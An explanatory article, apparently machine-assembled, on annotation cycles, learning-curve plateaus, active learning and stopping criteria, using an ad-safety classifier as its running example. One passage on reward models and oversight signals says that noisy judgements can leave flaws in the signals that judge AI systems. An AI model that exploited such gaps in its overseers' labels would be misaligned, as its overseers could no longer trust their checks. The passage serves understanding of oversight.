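# When repeated annotation and expert correction stop improving a trained model

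## What is an annotation cycle, and what does a plateau mean?

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that carry the right answer, called a label. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Unlabelled examples are usually cheap, but labelling them is not, so teams rarely label everything at the outset and instead work in rounds, called annotation cycles. In each cycle, the team chooses some examples, annotators label them or correct earlier labels, and the team retrains the model and measures its performance. An annotator is anyone who supplies labels, from a crowd worker to a pathologist, and an expert is an annotator with specialist knowledge of the task.

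Early cycles tend to bring large gains and later ones small gains, until the measured score reaches a plateau, where it no longer rises by an amount that matters. A plateau may mean that the work is finished, but it may also mean that the labels are bad, the instructions are vague or the test is too coarse. In those cases, stopping is the wrong response.

### One cycle, step by step

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Google for blocking unsafe ads. The task is difficult because an ad can be harmless by itself but offensive beside a particular search. For example, an ad for a "Night Out Dress" might appear when someone looks for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. Each label must therefore apply to a query and an ad together.

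Suppose the company starts with 500 labelled pairs and a pool of a million unlabelled ones. It also sets aside 1,000 pairs that its policy specialists have carefully labelled, and uses them only for measurement, never for training. These pairs form the gold set, which has the most trusted labels available.

The team trains a first model on the 500 pairs, and the model then assigns every pair in the pool a probability of being unsafe. Labelling a random sample of the pool would waste most of the annotators' time, because unsafe ads are rare. In the crowd-labelled data behind Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, about 95% of the roughly 100,000 labels in each set were benign. Active learning instead uses the model's own outputs to choose which examples people label. Its most common form is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples on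 which the model is least sure. With two classes, these are the examples whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 (Hino, 2020, *Active Learning*). For example, the team would send annotators a pair scored 0.52 and leave one scored 0.03 in the pool.

Hino gives a toy example of how many labels this could save. Items lie on a line from 0 to 1, and everything above some unknown threshold is positive. Finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand labels if the items come at random, but about ten if each new label goes to the midpoint of the stretch still in doubt. The example assumes two perfectly separable classes and labels that are always correct, and neither assumption holds in advertising. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022), in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, also warn that uncertainty sampling may be unreliable at the start, when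 the model has seen little data. And the fifty most uncertain pairs may all be near-copies of one ad, so teams often require variety as well. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language processing, found that uncertain cost savings, complicated setup and poor tooling remain obstacles to adopting active learning, much as a similar survey had found more than 15 years before.

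In the next step, labelling, Kumar and colleagues settled conflicts between raters by majority vote. They also tested the raters periodically on unambiguous examples and kept labels only from those who scored well and consistently. Such a test catches careless raters but cannot show how anyone handles a borderline pair, so a gold set for measuring the model needs hard cases too.

Experts then correct the raters' mistakes. Expert time is scarce, so the team has to choose which labels they review. Google's reviewers looked at likely mislabels, such as pairs labeled "offensive" that an early model had confidently scored as harmless. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026), a study of microscope images, uses the same idea in a full loop. It compares the outputs of two models with the crowd's labels, adds up the inconsistencies in each image and sends the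 most inconsistent images to pathologists. It then adds the corrected labels to the clean data and removes the crowd's versions from the noisy data. In this study, a high inconsistency score can mean that the crowd made a mistake or that the deposit is hard for anybody to identify.

The team now retrains the model on the enlarged and corrected data and runs it on the gold set. The team then compares the number of unsafe pairs the model missed and the number of safe pairs it blocked with the previous cycle's counts, and either starts another cycle or stops.

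A stopping criterion is the rule for that last choice, made up of a quantity to track and a condition on it. For example, a team might stop when recall, the share of unsafe pairs that the model catches, has risen by less than one percentage point in each of three successive cycles. Many teams use a blunter rule, like the one in *General Hazard Detection* (2026), where the loop runs until the annotation budget is gone. In *From Selection to Generation*, Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) list a spent budget and a converged model as the usual endings, and they point out that when a large language model chooses or labels the examples, the budget has to cover the cost of prompting it. Running out of money is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't show whether the model had stopped improving.

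### Agreement beyond chance

Every step above relies on people's labels, so a team needs to know how consistent those labels are. The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters agree. On a lopsided task it flatters them, because two people who call nearly everything safe will agree nearly all the time without looking at the ads. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

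Suppose two raters label the same 100 pairs.

| | Second rater: unsafe | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: unsafe | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First rater: safe | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The raters agree on 15 + 70 = 85 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each used the labels at the same rates but assigned them at random. The first rater says "unsafe" 25% of the time and the second 20%, so both would say "unsafe" on 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of the pairs and "safe" on 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, which is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57.

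Correcting for chance agreement matters more as unsafe items get rarer. If two raters each marked 5% of items unsafe at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them. A vendor who reported 90% raw agreement on such data would not have shown that its raters agree more often than chance.

Kappa measures how consistently raters agree with one another, but they can agree on a wrong label. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) therefore consider it alongside correctness, measured against a gold set that specialists have labelled and adjudicated. They take low kappa as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor rater training. High kappa with low correctness suggests that the raters are all making the same mistake.

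Agreement among experts can also serve as a benchmark for the model, whether or not it is an upper limit on the model's performance. Google Research used it this way when it fine-tuned two models over several cycles on small sets of curated examples. Every model plateaued below the level of agreement among the experts. The team stopped after six cycles on the simpler task, with about 400 training examples, and after five on the harder one, with about 250. The experts evidently shared some distinctions that the models had not learned, but the flat score alone is not enough to determine why.

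### Five causes of a plateau

Sometimes the model has nothing new to learn from the remaining examples. It already classifies the rest of the pool correctly, so new labels only confirm its predictions. The remedy is to stop annotating, after checking that the pool doesn't omit kinds of examples that exist outside it. Kumar and colleagues drew their examples both from ads that users had seen and from ads that existing filters had rejected. If they had used only the ads that users had seen, the model could not have learned the offences that those filters were catching, but its score on a gold set from the same source could still have levelled off.

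A plateau can also occur because the model cannot represent the distinction. For example, a classifier that receives the ad but not the query gets the same input for the party dress whether an adult or a child's parent is searching, yet the label is "safe" in one case and "unsafe" in the other. More labels would not help, so the team has to change the model or its inputs. A network that is too small can fail in the same way, though the cause is harder to see. The natural test is to train a larger one on the same data.

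Kumar and colleagues found that this remedy had limits. Their first classifier was shallow, but deeper versions often became more confident in wrong predictions. They concluded that the quality of the human annotations capped performance. Their replacement used the same input features and cut the serving of offensive pairs by more than 80%, but it combined a large pretrained model, a search for rare offensive examples and a huge volume of machine-made labels. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the old plateau came from the labels and how much from the model.

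When wrong labels cause a plateau, how the team should fix them depends on the kind of error. Random error differs from annotator to annotator and tends to cancel when a team pools several labels. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three non-expert raters was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single rater. Shared error consists of mistakes that annotators make in the same direction on the same kind of example, so voting doesn't remove it. If the guidelines illustrate "dangerous products" only with weapons, every rater may approve the same ads for diet pills, and more cycles will then reinforce the mistake in the model. To fix shared error, the team has to retrain the raters on the rule they misapplied and correct the old labels that depend on it.

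The task may also have no settled answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an ad for an adult-themed latex mask that appeared for the search "halloween costumes". They consider the ad acceptable for someone searching for that specific product but inappropriate for such a broad query. Two careful raters can disagree about how broad is too broad, and neither is wrong until someone decides where the line is. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes one way to look for such cases. Two experts trained in the policy label the same images independently, without knowing how the researchers chose each image or what any model's output was. The paper uses their disagreement rate to measure ambiguity rather than accuracy, which it notes would require a further step of adjudication.

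The remedy for an unsettled task is to rewrite the instructions, but this creates further work because existing labels, including those in the gold set, follow the old rule. When a policy changes at Pinterest, specialists relabel the gold set, and the team records which items moved from one label to another. From then on, it scores raters and models only against the new labels. A change in a model's score after the switch may reflect the new rule rather than a change in the model.

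The last possibility is that the model is improving but the measurement doesn't show it, usually because the evaluation set is too small. If 5% of the company's 1,000 gold pairs are unsafe, matching the rate in its ad stream, the set contains only 50 unsafe pairs, and catching one more raises recall by two points. The one-point stopping criterion suggested earlier could not work on such a set. Google Research had about 250 evaluation examples for its simpler task. For a classifier that is right 85% of the time, a random sample of that size estimates accuracy only to within about four points either way, and that margin is larger than the gain a late cycle is likely to bring.

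Coverage matters as well, since a gold set with no diet-pill ads can't be used to measure progress on them. Tian and colleagues sort images into 256 clusters by visual content and track how many of the clusters their gold set reaches. They also periodically run an unchanged model on an unchanged gold set. Any significant change in that score has to come from the system itself, for instance from a software bug. The remedy for all of these problems is a larger gold set with more of the rare class and wider coverage, along with a repeated control run. It makes sense to improve the measurement before trying other remedies, because a team would judge their success by the same score.

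### When the labels train a judge

The cycle that produces training labels for the ad classifier also produces them for models that judge the behaviour of AI systems. A reward model is trained on human judgements to score outputs. Typically, an annotator reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and the reward model learns to score that reply higher. The policy is the model whose outputs are scored and which is trained further to produce higher-scoring ones; the term is unrelated to content policy. An oversight signal is, more broadly, the output of any model or procedure that judges another AI system's behaviour, whether for training or for monitoring. Google's ad system had such a signal, because Kumar and colleagues used a separate large model to judge what the classifier let through in live traffic. On borderline test cases where that model and the specialists disagreed,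 a panel of policy experts agreed with the model more often than with the specialists.

Annotators who label for a reward model are often unsure of the right answer. An ad takes seconds to look at, but two long legal analyses, or two programs of several hundred lines, may each contain a different error, and the annotator may lack the time or training to find either one. Sometimes both replies are sound and the choice is a matter of taste. Xia and colleagues note that differences in expertise, cognitive bias and consistency lead to noisy labels and disagreement. The extreme case is a model more capable than the people who judge it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls research on aligning such models "scalable oversight". The five-way diagnosis relies on a gold set throughout, so where experts cannot supply trusted answers, a team has no direct way to tell a shared error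 from a correct consensus.

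## Why does each further label tend to help less?

Gains shrink from cycle to cycle even when the labels are correct, the task definition is settled and the measurement is sound. A learning curve shows this by plotting a model's error on new examples against the number of labelled training examples. Many researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against passes over a fixed dataset, which Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call a training curve. They define the learning curve as an average over many training sets of each size, since a single set may be unusually good or bad. An annotation project has only one training set per cycle, so its curve will be bumpier than this average.

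### The usual formula

The most common formula for the curve is

error(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

The number of labels is n, and c is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The second term is the part of the error that labels can remove. Its size depends on a, and b controls how quickly it falls as n grows. Researchers call this a power law because the second term changes as a fixed power of n. Suppose c = 0.10, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. The removable error is then 0.8 divided by the square root of n.

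| Labels | Error | Gain over previous row | Extra labels per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | – | – |
| 400 | 0.14 | 4 points | 75 |
| 1,600 | 0.12 | 2 points | 600 |
| 6,400 | 0.11 | 1 point | 4,800 |

Every fourfold increase in labels halves the removable error, so the first 300 extra labels reduce it by four percentage points and the last 4,800 by only one. If b were 0.25, halving the removable error would take sixteen times as many labels.

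Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, attributes the floor, c, to noise in the data or to a model that cannot represent the right answer. More labels of the same kind cannot lower it.

The formula also doesn't describe the start of the curve. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) divides the curve into a small-data region that starts at random guessing, the power-law region, and the approach to the floor. If the first cycle improves the model only a little, the model may still be in the small-data region.

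### Why rare cases are left until last

Hutter offers a toy model of how the power law arises. A learner memorises the label of every item it sees and makes mistakes only on new ones. If item i turns up with probability θ_i, the chance that it is missing from the first n examples and then comes next is θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n. The expected error is the sum of this probability over all items.

How fast the error falls depends on how common each item is. If there are m equally common items, the error after n labels is roughly proportional to e^(−n/m), so each further m labels remove about 63% of the remaining error. Real data usually have a few very common items and many rare ones, as with words in a text. Hutter shows that if the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the error falls as n^(−β), where β = α/(1 + α). With α = 1, the tenth most common item is a hundred times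 rarer than the first, and β is 0.5, the exponent in the table.

After n labels, most of the remaining error comes from items that appear about once in n examples. That is about once in 100 examples after 100 labels, and about once in 6,400 after 6,400. A random batch consists mostly of items the model already gets right, and their share grows as the model improves.

Real models do more than memorise. A classifier trained on one party dress may handle another correctly without a label for it. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) argues that memorisation can produce a power law but cannot explain how generalisation improves. Hutter's model is best used to explain why rare cases take so many labels to cover, and it can't supply the exponent for a real classifier.

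### Forecasting from early rounds

A team that knew its curve could calculate how much the next thousand labels would improve its model's score. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes how to estimate the curve. The team draws nested subsets of the data it already has, trains a model on each and records the scores. It fits a, b and c to those scores, then solves for the smallest n that reaches its target. After collecting that many examples, it retrains, adds the new score and fits the curve again.

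In the example above, a team with 1,600 labels would have errors of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.12 at its three sizes. The gain halves with each fourfold increase, so the team would correctly forecast 0.11 at 6,400 labels and a floor of 0.10. It gets this right because its scores are exact and it chose the right formula. Small departures from either condition change the forecast a good deal:

| What the team fits | Forecast at 6,400 labels | Floor |
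|---|---|---|
| Power law, exact scores | 0.110 | 0.100 |
| Power law, last score measured as 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.116 |
| Power law, last score measured as 0.115 | 0.099 | 0.073 |
| Exponential curve, exact scores | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Suppose the target is 0.11, which actually takes 6,400 labels to reach. If the last score came out at 0.125, the team would conclude that no number of labels could reach the target. If it came out at 0.115, they would expect to need about 2,300. An error of half a point in that score is enough to cause either mistake, and the sampling error of a single score on 1,000 examples is about one point.

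The last row of the table involves no measurement error. An exponential curve, in which each label removes a fixed share of the removable error, can pass through the same three points and then go flat at 12%. A team that chose this curve would stop labelling, while one that chose the power law might continue. *SpiderNets* (2025), a study of vision models that predict how much fear an image provokes, fitted an exponential curve to results from 50 to 313 images and used it to calculate how many images would bring 95% of the total improvement. That estimate is reliable only if the models would not keep improving slowly after the fitted curve goes flat.

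Mahmood and colleagues found errors of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their model needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four formulas to results from up to 600,000 images. The formulas' predictions of accuracy at 900,000 images were off by 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Because the accuracy curve is nearly flat late in a project, a small error in predicted accuracy becomes a large error in the number of labels. When the researchers started from only 10% of ImageNet, the formula with the lowest error in predicted accuracy gave a first-round estimate of about 4.5 million images.

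One remedy is to collect data in up to five rounds, refitting the power-law forecast after each, and to aim slightly above the target by a margin tuned on an earlier task. In the worst case among simulated ImageNet projects, a single round gathered only 43% of the images needed. Five rounds raised that to 85%, and adding the margin raised it to 107%. With only one round, however, adding the margin turned a large shortfall on one driving-scene task into more than twenty times the data needed. All of these simulations kept the same model throughout, so a team that changes its model midway should not reuse the old curve.

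Forecasts of a learning curve from pilot data are still not dependable. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes their accuracy as variable. One difficulty is that the real curve may not have the assumed shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained more than twenty kinds of classical learner on tabular datasets at closely spaced sizes, with 25 repetitions of each. They tested whether error always fell with more data and whether the gains always shrank. About 14% of the curves significantly violated at least one of these conditions. Some had a temporary peak in error, some got worse without recovering, and a few improved abruptly. On curves where more data sometimes hurt, the typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times as large as on the other curves.

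Violations occurred in 1.5% of curves for decision trees and 28% for small neural networks, although standardising the inputs removed most of the networks' violations. The experiments used default settings and tabular data, so the percentages need not hold for a language model. But the results do show that one flat or bad cycle is weak evidence that a model has reached its floor.

### How pretraining shifts the curve

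A pretrained model has already learned general features from a lot of other data, so it has less left to learn from the labels. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on chest X-rays by comparing ResNet-50, an older network pretrained on general photographs, with three models pretrained on medical images. They froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, for 21 findings. They scored the classifiers by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

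For a mass in a lobe of the lung, ResNet-50 scored 0.71 with all the available training data and the best medical model scored 0.96. The researchers also fitted power laws to small samples and estimated that, to score 0.90, the best medical model would need 53 positive cases and ResNet-50 would need over a million. Each positive case came with five negative ones, so the best medical model would need about 320 labelled images in total.

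The measured scores are stronger evidence than these estimated counts, because the fitting procedure forced the eventual score to be at least 0.80. For collarbone fractures, none of the four networks scored above 0.74 with all the data, so a forecast for that finding reflects the constraint as much as the images. Medical pretraining also did not always reduce the estimate. For one abnormality of the diaphragm, the model that did best on lung masses needed an estimated 8,954 cases, compared with 1,805 for ResNet-50.

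In *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić (2025) studied text classification with language models and very few labels. Training a small set of added parameters consistently beat retraining the whole model, by the widest margin when combined with active learning. The fine-tuning method, as well as the pretrained model, therefore affects how much a team gains from its first labels. Pretraining can also make improvement level off sooner, after a few hundred labels in Google Research's project, which leaves fewer cycles in which to learn the shape of the curve.

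### Why active learning's lead shrinks

Active learning selects which examples to label, rather than drawing them at random, to try to avoid the many labels that the tail requires. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) associates exponential curves with learning in which every trial removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. Hino's search for a threshold works this way, because each label halves the range where the threshold could be. When selection succeeds on a real task, the learning curve is steeper at the start than under random sampling.

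Active learning's lead over random sampling cannot last, because the pool is finite. Imagine 10,000 ads, 500 of them unsafe. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 unsafe ads. If half the ads that a model selected were unsafe, 1,000 labels would find all 500. After that, the team using the model has no unsafe ads left to find, while the team sampling at random keeps finding about one in every 20 labels. Once both have labelled the whole pool, they have the same dataset, so active learning can reach the pool's limit sooner but can't raise it.

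The best rule for selecting examples can also change as labeling proceeds. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that start with examples typical of the pool while the model's uncertainty estimates are still unreliable, then switch to examples the model is uncertain about to refine the boundary between classes.

### Examples the model cannot learn

Active learning does not always gain a lead over random selection. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. They used five models and four datasets, with pools ranging from about 4,000 to about 900,000 examples. Each run began with 5% to 50% of the pool labelled and added another 10% per cycle. The researchers simulated the annotators by revealing labels that the datasets already contained. Active learning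 performed about as well as random selection or worse, except that one method had a slight advantage with one model on a small dataset.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the full data and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout training and barely varied. Many of these questions required reading text in the image or knowing what a symbol meant. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The researchers inspected 100 hard examples from each of two datasets, and all fell into groups like these.

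Uncertainty sampling selects unlearnable examples because the model's predictions on them are uncertain. Labeling them doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the next batch contains more of the same kind. In the experiments, the active methods selected unlearnable examples in the early cycles and moved to easier ones only when few unlearnable ones were left. Random selection picked both kinds in proportion, so it reached the useful examples earlier.

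Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the hardest examples from the pool. When they removed half the pool, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection to reach the same performance. Removing 25% helped less, and removing 10% helped even less. This is good evidence that the outliers were holding active learning back, but a team couldn't use this method directly, because identifying the outliers this way required labels for the whole pool.

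Whether an example is unlearnable also depends on the model. A newer model that can read text may learn from questions that 2021 models could not, but an ambiguous question about a shelf stays ambiguous for any model. A practical precaution is to label a small random batch alongside each selected batch. If the random batches still improve the model and the selected batches don't, the plateau comes from the selection rule.

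### Writing examples to defeat the model

A team can also ask people to write new examples instead of choosing from a pool. In adversarial data collection, annotators try to write examples that people can answer correctly but the current model gets wrong. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of this process on the task of deciding whether a sentence definitely follows from a paragraph.

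The researchers used ten paragraphs and three separate groups of crowd workers. One group wrote sentences without trying to fool a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, and the last two groups earned a bonus for each valid sentence that fooled the model. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers kept a sentence only if the first three checkers agreed or, failing that, four out of five did. They measured progress on about 980 test sentences that experts wrote without trying to fool a model.

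Training on ordinary examples worked best for the first four rounds, but accuracy then quickly levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on adversarial examples, which were written to fool each updated version of it, made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies roughly 79% for the other model. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but the researchers still judged them better value over a long project.

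The plateau comes later largely because the model that writers try to fool keeps changing. Writers with no model to fool tend to return to familiar kinds of sentence, from which the model soon learns little. Once retraining fixes a weakness, writers can no longer earn the bonus by exploiting it and have to find another. Sentences became more complex from round to round in the group with an updated model, while complexity stayed roughly constant in the other two. In Hutter's terms, the bonus pays people to search the tail. The agreement check also kept out many of the ambiguous questions that uncertainty sampling keeps selecting, though it couldn't exclude sentences that were clear to people but beyond the model's ability.

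Wallace and colleagues plausibly suggest that the slow start happens because a small set of varied and difficult examples is hard for a model to learn from. The benefit would then appear only once there are enough of them. A team that compared the two methods after three rounds would have chosen the wrong one for a long project.

The researchers stopped after 20 rounds because validation scores were beginning to level off, with the best model still almost nine points below the human accuracy of 93.2%. Training on hard examples about ten paragraphs had improved performance on those paragraphs, but the advantage did not carry over to two outside test sets, where models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from.

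## Which signals tell a team to stop labelling?

A team can score every new model on a gold set and stop labelling when the score levels off. But a gold set uses labels that could have gone into training, and sampling error on a small one can hide a late gain. Researchers have therefore looked for stopping criteria that need only the labelled examples, the unlabelled pool and the model, all of which an active learning project already has.

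Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, compared 13 stopping criteria. Each criterion tracks a quantity they call its metric, such as the model's uncertainty over the pool. The criterion may require the metric to reach a fixed threshold, level off, or peak and begin to fall.

Separating the metric from the condition is useful because either can fail on its own. A metric may follow accuracy closely but fluctuate so much that it crosses the threshold by chance in a single round. Another may be smooth and informative but never reach its threshold.

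### What the criteria track

Many stopping criteria track the model's confidence, on the assumption that a model with little left to learn will be sure about the remaining examples. How strict a criterion is depends on how it combines the model's uncertainty across those examples. Entropy-MCS uses only the highest entropy in the pool, where entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes, and stops labelling when that value is 0.01 or less. With two classes, the model would have to give about 99.9% probability to one of them for every example, so a single example that nobody could classify would keep the project running. A rule that averages uncertainty over the pool is less strict.

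Under another kind of confidence rule, the team stops when the model's average confidence has dropped for three rounds in a row. The idea is that once annotators have labelled all the informative examples, further labels may mislead the model and lower its confidence. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2009), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, note that this assumes the model cannot fully fit all the examples. If it can, its confidence may never drop.

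Expected error converts the same probabilities into an estimate of how often the model is wrong. If the model gives an ad a 97% chance of being safe, it expects to be wrong on such ads 3% of the time. The metric is the average of these chances over the pool:

expected error = average of (1 − probability of the most likely class)

The estimate of expected error is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. The deeper ad classifiers at Google became more confident in wrong predictions, and that misplaced confidence would have produced a low expected error.

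Criteria that estimate performance directly have a similar difficulty. One of them scores the model on each new batch after annotators have labelled it but before the model trains on it. This requires no extra labelling, but uncertainty sampling chose the batch because it was hard. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, warn that error rates measured on such examples are systematically too high. A model could be right on 98% of the pool and still fall below a 90% threshold on every batch. Another criterion needs no labels but again relies on the model's own probabilities, which it uses to estimate the F-measure, a single score that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that really are positive).

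A team can also ignore confidence and compare the labels that successive models predict. The simplest rule, classification change, stops labelling when two models in a row give the same label to every example left in the pool. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker's rule, stabilizing predictions, requires slightly less than perfect agreement, but over several rounds. Both rules work with any classifier, including one that doesn't output probabilities.

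### A limit on the change in error

The criteria above rest mostly on intuition and experiment. *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2021) instead derives a limit on how much a model's error can change when it is trained on one more label. The method needs a Bayesian model, which keeps a probability distribution over possible parameter values rather than a single set. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how much each new label shifts this distribution, and is zero if the distribution stays the same.

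If error runs from 0 to 1, the model's expected error cannot have changed by more than r in a given direction, where r solves

(1 + r)·ln(1 + r) − r = D

This is equivalent to Ishibashi and Hino's formula. When D is small, r is close to the square root of 2D, so at a divergence of 0.01 the error can change by up to about 14 points. To limit the change to one point, the divergence would have to fall to about 0.00005.

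The limit is too loose to estimate the actual change well, so Ishibashi and Hino use it as a relative measure. They calculate r for a rise and for a fall in error, add the two, and divide the sum by its value in the first round. The team stops labelling when this ratio drops below a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, a threshold of 0.05 means stopping when the limit falls below a twentieth of its initial size. In their experiments, one threshold could be used for different datasets as long as the type of model stayed the same. The derivation doesn't assume that the examples are independent, which suits active learning, where each choice of example depends on earlier labels.

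The same researchers had earlier tried to do without a threshold in *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2020). They applied a runs test to a similar series of limits to check whether high and low values occurred in random order. High values bunch together at the start and low ones at the end while the limits are still shrinking, but the two should mix once learning has converged. The researchers acknowledge that their data lack a property under which the test is known to be reasonably powerful, so it could miss a remaining trend.

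Further labels can add up to a sizeable improvement even when each one changes the model very little. On the example curve with a floor of 0.10, the 1,601st label lowers the error by about 0.0006 percentage points, but the next 4,800 labels together lower it by one percentage point. Any criterion that compares one model with the next can miss such slow improvement.

### Stabilizing predictions, step by step

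Before the first cycle, the team draws a random sample of unlabelled examples as the stop set. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker used 2,000. The stop set needs no labels, so it can be much larger than a gold set. Its examples also remain in the pool, and if the model selects one, annotators label it and it stays in the stop set. In early trials the researchers excluded the stop set from the pool, and their models' F-measure was a few points lower, presumably because some of the most informative examples could not be selected for labelling.

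After each cycle, the new model classifies the whole stop set, and the team calculates Cohen's kappa between the new model's predictions and the previous model's, treating the two models as the raters. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker first considered raw agreement, but the right cutoff varied between datasets because the level of chance agreement varied.

Suppose two successive models each mark half of 2,000 ads as unsafe. Chance agreement is 0.5, and the models can disagree on ten ads before kappa falls below 0.99. If each marks only 5% as unsafe, chance agreement is 0.905, and two disagreements lower kappa to 0.989. Raw agreement is 99.5% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

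The team then averages the three most recent values of kappa, since two successive models can agree closely by chance. It stops labelling when the average reaches 0.99. If kappa over the first four comparisons is 0.960, 0.985, 0.992 and 0.994, the average is 0.979 after the third comparison and 0.990 after the fourth, so the team stops after the fourth.

Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker tested the rule on 11 tasks, including spam filtering and finding the names of proteins in biomedical text. They fixed the cutoff and the number of rounds beforehand on separate data. The rule stopped after 2,152 labels on average, with an F-measure of 81.7 out of 100. Training on all the data took 28,509 labels on average and gave 81.3. A rule that stopped when confidence fell did much worse. It stopped after 181 labels on a set of newsgroup tasks, with an F-measure of 18, and used all 56,000 labels on one of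 the spam tasks.

Stopping early hurts some tasks more than the averages suggest. In finding DNA names, the stabilizing predictions rule stopped labelling after 4,020 labels with an F-measure of 82.4, and the full 67,220 labels would have given 84.3. Whether two points are worth 63,000 labels depends on how much harm a missed name does, which the rule doesn't measure. A team can make the rule stricter or looser. On the smaller spam dataset, a cutoff of 0.97 reduced the labels from 326 to 224 and the F-measure from 94.6 to 90.9, while a cutoff of 0.995 raised them to 364 and 96.0. Averaging over six rounds instead of three added 40 labels and barely changed the F-measure.

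Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2013), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, later showed why high kappa should go with stable performance. If kappa between two models is above a cutoff T, their true F-measures on the stop set, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most

4(1 − T) / T

At T = 0.99 this limit is about 0.04, or four points. The proof first shows that the two models can disagree on only about two examples for every hundred that both call positive. It then assumes the worst case, in which the same model is right every time they disagree. If every example that both models call positive really is positive, the limit halves to two points. The limit applies only to one pair of successive models, so small changes in the same direction could still add up over many rounds.

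### Why the choice of stop set matters

The guarantee covers only the stop set. It also applies to new data if the stop set is a large random sample of the data the model will process in use. For the ad classifier, that data includes ads that existing filters rejected.

The size of the stop set matters because kappa measured on a sample is only an estimate. Bloodgood and Grothendieck show that its variance is inversely proportional to the size of the stop set and can become large when nearly all examples belong to one class. They judged 2,000 examples sufficient for the original tasks, but the average variance they report implies a standard error of about 0.005, which is half the distance between 0.99 and perfect agreement. They suggest checking the variance before stopping and enlarging the stop set if the variance is too high.

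A convenient alternative is to use whatever remains in the unlabelled pool. Kurlandski and Bloodgood (2022) tested this in *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification*. Uncertainty sampling keeps removing the hardest examples, so the remaining pool gets easier. Successive models then agree more readily on it, and the stabilizing predictions method stops sooner. Confidence rules stop later, probably because removing the uncertain examples keeps average confidence from falling.

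| Criterion | Stop set | Share of data labelled | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing predictions | Fixed random sample | 8.5% | 86.5 |
| Stabilizing predictions | Remaining pool | 7.7% | 86.3 |
| Declining confidence | Fixed random sample | 18.2% | 79.4 |
| Declining confidence | Remaining pool | 86.0% | 80.1 |

The figures for declining confidence include a sixth, harder dataset, so F-measures can be compared within each criterion but not between the two. With the remaining pool as its stop set, declining confidence used nearly five times as many labels and gained less than one point in F-measure. The choice of stop set made little difference to the stabilizing predictions criterion.

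Kurlandski and Bloodgood did this work because an earlier study, which used the remaining pool as its stop set, had concluded that the stabilizing predictions method stops too soon. They could not rerun that study because its dataset was private. Their own results shifted in the direction they expected, but so little that the choice of stop set may not fully explain the earlier finding. A fixed random sample is still the better choice, since it takes no extra work and avoids the large failures of the confidence rules.

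### How thirteen criteria compared

The inventors had tested most of the criteria on a handful of datasets, which made it hard to choose among them. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues ran all 13 under the same conditions on nine datasets of 3,190 to 58,509 examples each. They used a support vector machine, which draws a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; and a small neural network.

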